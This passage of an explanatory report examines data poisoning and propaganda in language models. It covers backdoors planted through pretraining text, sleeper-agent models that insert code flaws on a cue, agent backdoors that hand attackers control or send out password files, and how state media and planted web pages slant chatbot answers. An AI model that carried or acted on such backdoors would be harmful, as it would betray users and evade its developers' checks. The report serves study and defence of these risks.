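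The clearest result involved a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which repeated a false Kremlin story about US-Ukrainian biological weapons laboratories. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, and the model completed it almost verbatim. The model did nearly the same with a press release about a Chinese state television documentary. The release had appeared on sites linked to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names.

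DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any pages from another operation, the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of them from the campaign's site Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl never captured the text of Glassbridge's own news articles because it loads through JavaScript. It saved empty pages instead, much as it saves empty advert slots.

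A model's ability to complete a text is strong evidence that it learned the text, but weaker evidence of where it learned it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected passages the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages, often because near-copies remained. When the researchers also removed close matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Llama could therefore have learned the RT article from reposts on other sites, and blocking RT's domain might not have kept it out.

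A failed completion is also hard to interpret. Models can reproduce only some of the text they train on, so Llama may have been trained on Reliable Russian News and picked up its claims without memorising its sentences. DFRLab took the failure to mean that a site in the archive doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. Meta's filters may well have removed the site, but the test cannot confirm that.

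DFRLab nevertheless concluded that training data "has already been compromised". There is good evidence that Llama learned RT's article, but RT published it as ordinary news, and nobody has shown that it was aimed at language models. The audit shows only that Common Crawl saved the Pravda pages. Most of them appeared after Llama's training cutoff, so the model could not have learned them, and in April 2026 DFRLab had no newer model that was large and open enough to repeat the test on.

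## What planted text does to a trained model

Planted text that gets through the filters changes a chatbot's answers only if the model learns from it in pretraining and retains what it learned through post-training. Researchers study this by pretraining models with and without planted text and comparing them.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who supplied 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. In a training set the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 6 billion tokens, or about fifty thousand novels. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train large models on more text.

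Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set to teach the model to write gibberish whenever a particular cue appeared.

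They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, exp(average of −log *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team ran 300 ordinary passages through each model with and without the cue. An increase of 50 makes text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the cue raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack never worked with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

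The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage when the team planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They found the same in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Meta model to refuse harmful requests unless a cue was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

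A likely reason is that a model predicts each token from the text before it. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 honest articles about the Karsel dam and an attacker adds 250 that blame saboteurs. The model will learn mostly from the honest ones. But if the attacker's articles contain a cue that appears nowhere else, every passage with that cue comes from the attacker, however much clean text the training set contains. How far an attacker can slant the model on a subject without such a cue probably depends on their share of the text about it.

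Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that all contained the same cue. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, which contained no German words, and the copy still answered in English. When they added 100,000 clean lists without the cue, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of test prompts that contained the cue, and to none of the others. The team's explanation is that without the clean lists for contrast, nothing in the training data shows whether the odd behaviour belongs to the cue or to the task of listing numbers.

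The attacker still needs a minimum number of examples. In a related experiment, Clarke and colleagues cut the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the dataset the same size, and the attack's success rate fell from 77.3 to 7.7 per cent. They tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so they could not say whether clean text also makes poisoning more effective in pretraining.

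Anthropic, which ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems to, because getting text into a training set is harder than writing 250 documents. An attacker who could get even one page in could make that page longer.

### Backdoors that survive post-training

The 250-document study used models without post-training, so it could not show whether a backdoor would reach users. The best-known evidence on that question comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws into code when a cue was present, then gave the models ordinary safety training. The backdoors survived training on sample answers, reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts), and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the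 bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely, as Huang, Puri and colleagues recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only post on the web can't fine-tune the model, so Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned, then post-trained the models on clean sample answers and preference pairs.

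A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived safety training, even at a poison rate of 0.001 per cent. In some models, the cue produced gibberish in nearly every reply. Another backdoor, which made models reveal the text they had been given, survived in models with more than a billion parameters. A third, intended to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure, though the cue often made their answers incoherent.

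Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents, models that can take actions on a computer, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token pretraining set drawn from FineWeb with a rule that, when a cue appeared, the agent should run a command giving an attacker control of the user's machine. They then turned the models into agents using sample answers, preference pairs and practice tasks, none of which contained the rule.

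Each agent was tested on about 1,000 requests that had not appeared in training, with 32 attempts at each request. The results below are for a cue that looked like ordinary text.

| Model size (parameters) | Requests on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries | Lowest and highest of three training runs | Share of all single tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
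| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

The 92.7 per cent figure applies to an attacker who can try repeatedly; a single request set off the command about half the time. If each try had independently had that same chance, 32 tries would almost always have included a success, so the agent must have run the command often on some requests and rarely or never on others.

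Post-training barely affected the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate over 32 tries was 92.0 per cent after the sample answers, 91.3 per cent after the preference pairs and 92.7 per cent after the practice tasks. The style of the planted text mattered much more. Text in a different style, planted at the same rate and with the same cue, reached a success rate of only 3.2 per cent.

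A developer running ordinary capability tests would not have detected the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. The poisoned agents ran the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries when the request did not contain the cue. Clean models never ran it, with or without the cue.

### Planted preferences

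A slant, unlike a backdoor, can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Graf and colleagues tested whether the kind of text an attacker might post in comments could bias a model toward one company over a rival. They tested three pairs of rivals, including Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter, then trained them on clean sample answers about chat and safety. At each stage, they compared the probabilities the model gave to two versions of an answer that were identical except that the company names were swapped.

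At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest base model preferred the attacker's company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model, a shift of 19 points. After the clean training, the shift was only 2.6 points, which is hard to tell from chance with 20 test questions for each pair of companies. Two other styles of planted text left shifts of 2.2 and −0.3 points.

Larger models lost more of the preference during post-training. The smallest kept about 40 per cent of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent, even though the base models had shifted by similar amounts.

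Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran a similar test and got a different result. They planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and false answers in 50 factual ones, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After post-training, their models still leaned towards the planted answers on both kinds of question. Their post-training data differed from that of Graf and colleagues, and they added a stage of training on preference pairs. Neither experiment shows why one set of preferences lasted and the other mostly faded.

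Planted text can also give a model a broader disposition that outlasts post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the planted text described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations and made up about 1 per cent of the training data. The team gave their 6.9-billion-parameter models questions that offered a good and a bad action. The base model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained without them. After identical post-training, the rates were 9 and 34 per cent when the system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

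The bad examples had less effect. They raised the base model's rate from 45 to 51 per cent, and after post-training that model behaved better than the one with no planted text. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. An outsider posting on the web can't normally choose when in training a page will be used, though an employee might be able to.

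The effects of text planted in fine-tuning data may have fewer later training stages to survive. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used this method to plant attitudes towards named entities, and the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time on average across 32 training runs. In matching runs on clean data, the rate was 0.25 per cent.

### Why some planted behaviour fades

The simplest explanation for the difference between the agent's backdoor and the brand preference is that clean post-training rarely includes the backdoor's cue. The model therefore doesn't learn to respond to the cue differently, and the backdoor stays. Post-training does change ordinary answers, which a brand preference affects. On this view, training the Karsel chatbot to present both sides of disputes would weaken a general slant toward the sabotage story, but might not affect a backdoor that told the story only to certain users.

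The experiments suggest that rarity only partly explains what protects a backdoor. If it were the full explanation, the rarest cues should work best. Hu and colleagues also tried a string that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, and the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 10.5 per cent of those requests over 32 tries. The comparison wasn't exact, because the ordinary-looking cue appeared in requests to set up software, where running the planted command may have seemed more natural, while the rare one appeared in text attached to unrelated tasks.

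Some backdoors with cues also fade. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a cue was present. The cue worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but further training on clean preference data brought the rate close to zero. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found the same with their harmful-request backdoor. In both cases the later training contained many examples of refusing such requests without the cue, and the refusals seem to have carried over to requests with it. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* may have lasted because training a chatbot to be harmless in conversation has less to do with security flaws in code.

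Further training on coding can also make a backdoor in a coding agent fade. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor, planted in three existing models, that made them send out a file of passwords and keys. It worked every time at first. Fine-tuning on clean software tasks then cut the success rate to 8 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in a 7-billion one and 7 per cent in a 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning on further tasks left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. An attacker who prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for later training could keep its rate at 76 per cent.

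Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor was more likely to survive if it was strong to begin with and if the clean training moved the weights in directions that conflicted less with it. This finding fits most of the other results better than the rarity of the cue does. Planted behaviour lasts when later training has little to do with it, whether or not it has a cue. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* had no cue, but they concerned deception and the pursuit of power by AI systems, while the post-training safety data mostly concerned dangerous requests from users. This doesn't explain as well why the brand preferences planted by Graf and colleagues faded, since nobody has shown that their chat and safety data contained much about Boeing or Citroën.

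A model may keep some trace of a backdoor that no longer works. Sanderson and colleagues describe clean preference training as deactivating a backdoor rather than eliminating it. In one kind of pipeline they tested, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only a later stage failed, but poisoning both worked. Huang and colleagues removed backdoors from an 8-billion-parameter agent by planting one of their own and then training it away. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the old ones, and training it away removed almost all of the rest. One cleaned model acted normally, but the researchers still found some signs of the original cue in its internal calculations.

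### Comparing the amounts

The phrase "250 documents" can mislead readers about what it takes to plant a more complex behaviour. The experiments are easier to compare when measured in tokens.

| Experiment | Planted tokens | Poison rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.00016% | The cue produced gibberish in a base model |
| Hu and colleagues, agent with a rare cue, 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of requests in 32 tries, after post-training |
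| Graf and colleagues, brand preference, 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | 11.2 points in the base model, 2.3 after post-training |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues, gibberish, up to 7 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | The cue produced gibberish after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues, brand preference, 1.3 billion | 52 million | 0.1% | 19.0 points in the base model, 2.6 after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, agent with a rare cue, 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% of requests in 32 tries, after post-training |
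| Hu and colleagues, agent with an ordinary cue, 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of requests in 32 tries, after post-training |

About half a million tokens of planted text reliably taught a model to write gibberish but had very little effect on an agent. Hu and colleagues' smallest test used 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and the agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much planted text gave 0.8 per cent, so the difference is probably noise. Hu and colleagues did not test the more successful, ordinary-looking cue at these low poisoning rates.

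Their main result took 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times the number in the gibberish study. At the odds Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker who relied on comments would need about 380 million attempts to get that many documents through the filters. A state or a large spam operation might conceivably manage this, but it is far more work than writing 250 pages.

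Planting a hundred times as much poisoned text less than doubled the shift in the largest base model's brand preference, and the extra text made almost no difference after post-training.

### What carries over to frontier models

None of these experiments pretrained a model larger than 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers post-train them far more heavily. The results are hard to extrapolate to frontier models because scale affected each attack differently. As models grew, the number of documents needed for a gibberish backdoor stayed about the same, the agent backdoor became more effective, and the brand preference faded more in post-training.

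Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest agent, but their trend comes from three small models that differed in more than size. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Training a 4-billion-parameter model for much longer might give a different result.

Their post-training was also light. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it took about 6 per cent as much processor time as pretraining, and the reinforcement learning used only 200 practice tasks. Frontier developers train their agents on far more coding work. Judging by the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, that much training would probably weaken a backdoor like this one considerably but might not remove it.

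The 250-document result seems more likely to hold at larger sizes, at least for gibberish, because it held while the amount of training text grew more than fortyfold. But the largest model in that study was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a training set of 6 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 24 billion tokens apart. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, so the effect of one poisoned document might fade before the model reached the next. Larger models also learn more from each example, which would help the attacker, and nobody has measured which effect would be stronger.

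*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result makes data poisoning more plausible but doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The agent experiment came closer to that kind of harm, but it used far more poisoned data and taught the model to repeat one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to adapt an attack to the machine it was running on, or to hide a new flaw in each program it wrote.

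Developers could answer some of these questions themselves. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones still work after post-training.

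## How state-controlled media shape models through ordinary training data

In the experiments described so far, someone planted text to change a model. A government that controls its country's press can change a model without trying to. If the upstream government had its newspapers print the sabotage story only to convince its own citizens, it might still change a model.

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments already influence commercial chatbots this way. They ran six studies, five on China and one comparing 37 countries. Only one study provides direct evidence of cause, because in it they changed a model's training data and measured the effect. In the others, they looked for signs of state influence in existing datasets and models.

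### From party scripts to training data

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. In earlier work, members of the team identified 530,694 articles that newspapers published from such scripts. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the whole collection state-coordinated media. They then searched for its wording in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 per cent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

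About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

When the team searched the whole dataset for both state-coordinated text and wording from Chinese Wikipedia, the state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common. The paper also describes the overall figure as about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison is less fair because it counts state wording wherever it appeared and Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site.

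Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked the state newspapers' own sites would miss most of them. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site and a site for reading novels. Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article, often because a page combined several unrelated items.

This study shows that the party's wording is common in one open dataset. Commercial developers may filter their data differently, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised the wording. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases,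 which was at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

The team found that official phrases were harder to guess from their openings than ordinary ones. In a sample of Chinese web text, 6 per cent of the official openings had only one continuation, compared with 44 per cent of the ordinary ones. The models had therefore probably seen the official phrases in training, though perhaps in copies on other sites. Because the team chose the most distinctive phrases, these rates don't measure how much state media a model has learned. They also don't show that learning it changes a model's opinions.

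### The pretraining experiment

To test that, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text. They made three versions:

- one trained on scripted news,
- one trained on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length, and
- one trained on Chinese documents from CulturaX that did not contain state-coordinated text.

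The researchers gave each version the same light post-training in English, then asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training. If the extra pretraining had made no difference, each version would have given the more pro-government answer about half the time.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the altered model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80 per cent of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy. After 64,000 examples of scripted news, the altered model called China a democracy, while the version trained on the same amount of CulturaX text still called it an autocracy.

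All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the change came from training on Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with similar articles from the same controlled press. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which both share some characters with Chinese, and to a lesser extent in English. A newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same general pattern.

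The 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. Llama was trained on the scripted news after the rest of its pretraining data, and models are influenced more by the data they are trained on last. In commercial training, such articles would normally be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

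The scripted news had a smaller effect when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. This fits the earlier finding that planted behaviour lasts longer when later training is mostly unrelated to it. A developer that post-trains mainly in English may leave more of the slant in its model's Chinese answers.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the team asked GPT-3.5 questions such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?" in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, and 52.8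 per cent of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries and their leaders.

The team extended the test to more questions and models, using other AI models as judges. The Chinese answer about China was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. For both companies, this happened more often with the larger model. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

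These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. Chinese answers could be rated more favourable in every comparison and still be critical of the government. Comparing finished models also can't show where the difference came from. The pretraining experiment shows that state media could have caused it, and the memorised phrases suggest that the commercial models' training data included such text.

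The team repeated the comparison with 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the results showed the same pattern. In a sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half of the users wanted text written for them, such as a school essay, and about 30 per cent wanted an answer to a question. A slant in the requested text could therefore reach people who never read the conversation.

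### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere. The team chose 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the national language's speakers live, so that one government's control of the press could affect much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in its national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

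The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the one in the national language was slightly more critical. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

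This is a correlation. The six countries with the freest press were Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania, all in northern Europe. The six with the least free were India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Besides press freedom, the groups differ in wealth, and probably in how much people write online and how they write about authority. The China studies make state control a more convincing explanation, but the team did not repeat the pretraining experiment for Turkmenistan or any of the others.

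### Newer models

Most of the original language comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and the 37-country study from early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had largely retired the models tested by the time the paper appeared. Messing, a co-author, wrote that he had seen a lot of criticism of papers using old models, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones.

*Model Audit*, a page on the team's companion website, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries plus China, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

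In the original tests, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The new tests leave out any question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the questions in the Chinese-English test and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent in the international one. The results for these models therefore cover only the questions they answered in both languages, which may not be the most sensitive ones.

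The newer models also completed more of the official phrases. *Memorization Evidence* attributes this to their size and age, but some of the increase may come from differences in testing. The team told the new models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them longer replies than the old ones. Scoring counted a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies had more chances to match.

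DeepSeek V4 Pro praised the Chinese government in both Chinese and English. Its Chinese answers about China won only 59 per cent of comparisons with its English answers, which could make it look less biased than the American models. But when *Cross-Model Audit* compared the models with each other in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. The absence of a gap between languages therefore doesn't show that a model is neutral, although a gap can reveal a slant.

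### Other explanations

Models' answers about Denmark were no more favourable in Danish, as they should have been if writers' ordinary patriotism explained the results. When the team asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, the answers did not generally follow the same pattern, so the languages of less free countries don't simply produce more flattering answers about every government. Chinese-language answers may still reflect sincere opinions as well as official ones. Censorship makes the two hard to separate, because it removes critical opinions from ordinary websites too. This may be why even the CulturaX text without state-coordinated passages made Llama's answers more favourable.

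English isn't a neutral baseline either. The blog flyingpenguin objected that the paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda apply equally to American narratives in English. If so, the gap measures the difference between two slants. When the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the baseline for a sample of the international questions, the relationship with press freedom held, except for Claude Sonnet with the Chinese baseline. So the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of English, but the test doesn't show what a neutral answer would be. The team also agrees that any large institution, including a company or a church, could influence models in the same way.

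Differences between Chinese-speaking and English-speaking users can't directly explain the gap, since the team asked the same questions in both languages. Users could still have influenced the models earlier if developers trained on their conversations or ratings. Comparing finished models can't rule that out, but the Llama experiment shows that a gap can arise without any user feedback.

The developers' own post-training is the hardest explanation to exclude. A company might do more in English than in other languages to teach its model to discuss authoritarian governments critically. The pretraining experiment held post-training constant, so it shows that training data alone can make answers more favourable, but it can't show how much of the gap in GPT-5.5 or Claude comes from the data. The two causes may also work together, with state media supplying the slant and English post-training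 removing it mostly from English answers.

For DeepSeek, the developer's choices probably matter more. When the team compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99 per cent of the questions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) asked R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. The answers differed by model and by language. Such bilingual tests can compare companies, but they can't separate the effects of a company's choice of data from those of its post-training.

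Together, the studies make it likely that state-controlled media contribute to the gap in commercial models, but they don't establish how large that contribution is. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, told readers to expect chatbots to "parrot propaganda". That is an overstatement for most of the models tested, whose answers were more favourable in one language but not necessarily propaganda.

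### Why this is hard to call poisoning

State media can influence a model without anyone breaking into a developer's servers or writing text for crawlers. They are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers require a subscription. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), most major traditional news sites also block AI companies' crawlers because those companies don't pay for access. Censorship also removes some of the text that would contradict the government's version, and filtering out propaganda doesn't restore investigations that newspapers weren't allowed to print.

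A government that shapes its press for its own public may affect a model much as a data poisoner does, but unlike the poisoner, it isn't trying to change the model. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism conceptually similar to poisoning but say it does not necessarily require intent. The mechanism also doesn't violate the model's integrity.

The same process can also make a chatbot more useful, since most parents would want it to learn their government's vaccine schedule. The team expects an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrasing, and publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Health ministries' vaccine schedules meet some of these conditions. In a smaller study covering 59 countries, the team asked three models in each country's language when children should receive particular doses.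 The models most often gave the American schedule. But where the local schedule differed, they were more likely to give it if few people elsewhere spoke the language.

A government could start trying to influence models without changing the text of its articles. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written for Good Authority, the team said they had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, but expected them to try if they weren't already doing so. Researchers already disagree about whether the Pravda network is such an attempt. If the upstream government began printing extra articles about Karsel for chatbots to learn from, that would be LLM grooming, even if each article were identical to one it had printed for its own citizens. A developer couldn't tell the two kinds apart by reading them. It could remove both, but the model would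 then have less information about the country.

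## Manipulation through live web search

Text planted in training data can't affect a chatbot until the developer releases a model trained on it, but a chatbot that searches the web can use a planted page on the day it appears. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, 42 per cent of US adults use AI chatbots to look for information.

### How a chatbot finds, reads and cites a page

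Suppose the student asks when engineers last inspected the Karsel dam. Chatbots differ in the details, but most of those that use retrieval work roughly like this:

1. The model decides whether to search or to rely on what it learned in training. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more short queries, such as "Karsel dam last safety inspection".
2. A search engine compares the queries with its index, a stored and constantly updated record of web pages, and returns a ranked list.
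3. The model, or the software around it, picks a few pages from the list and fetches their text. It may keep only the passages that best match the query.
4. The software puts these passages in front of the model along with the student's question. The passages make some answers much more likely than others.
5. The chatbot adds links to some of the pages it used.

A planted page has to get through all of these steps, but it faces far less competition than it would in training, where it would be a few hundred tokens among trillions. In a live search, it may be one of five pages that the model reads before answering, or the only one that mentions an inspection. Search engines revisit busy news sites many times a day, so a new page can reach a chatbot within hours. Miller, a researcher on information warfare, writes in *AI Manipulation* that this kind of attack works on the live web "without touching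 the model at all".

The developer can also undo the damage quickly, because the false inspection date is on a web page and not in the model's weights. Once the developer removes that site from the search results, the next student gets an answer without the false date, and nobody has to retrain the model. But if the model also learned the story in training, it can keep repeating it without linking to a source.

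### NewsGuard's 33 per cent

The best-known claim about this kind of manipulation concerns the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites whose pages also turned up in Common Crawl. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated these stories 33 per cent of the time, according to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

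Sadeghi and Blachez also argued that the network was doing this deliberately. They cited its output of 3.6 million articles in 2024 and a talk that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, gave to Russian officials in Moscow. Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The talk is evidence that at least one propagandist had this idea, but not that it worked.

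The 33 per cent failure rate applies only to questions about stories that NewsGuard already knew were false and had been spread by the network. Most people never ask a chatbot about such stories. News coverage tended not to mention that the questions were limited to them. The headline of AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) gives the figure as "33.5% of the time", which a reader could easily take to mean a third of all answers.

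### A smaller figure from some of the same questions

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also said NewsGuard had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up false claims that chatbots repeated with those they flagged as disinformation.

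They ran their own test on 22 April 2025 with ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, five closely matched very specific claims in Pravda articles, and three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and scored the 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, confirmed a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 per cent.

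The choice of questions can't explain the whole difference from NewsGuard's figure. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had come from those prompts, their rate would have been 13 per cent, well below NewsGuard's 33. The rest of the gap must come from some mixture of differences in scoring, the other chatbots that NewsGuard tested, its other stories, and changes to the chatbots between the two tests.

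The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be. When the team repeated a prompt, three of the four chatbots changed their verdict on the false claim only 3 to 4 per cent of the time, so most of the answers were near-duplicates. The result is based on just 13 prompts, and a different 13 might have given a noticeably different figure. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary for this reason.

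### Six thousand questions

Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro built an automated test to get around this problem, described in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). Their software writes questions from samples of news items and documented Kremlin propaganda. It then checks whether each answer makes arguments that match a Kremlin narrative, whether it gives the Kremlin's view of events without correcting it, and whether it cites a known propaganda outlet.

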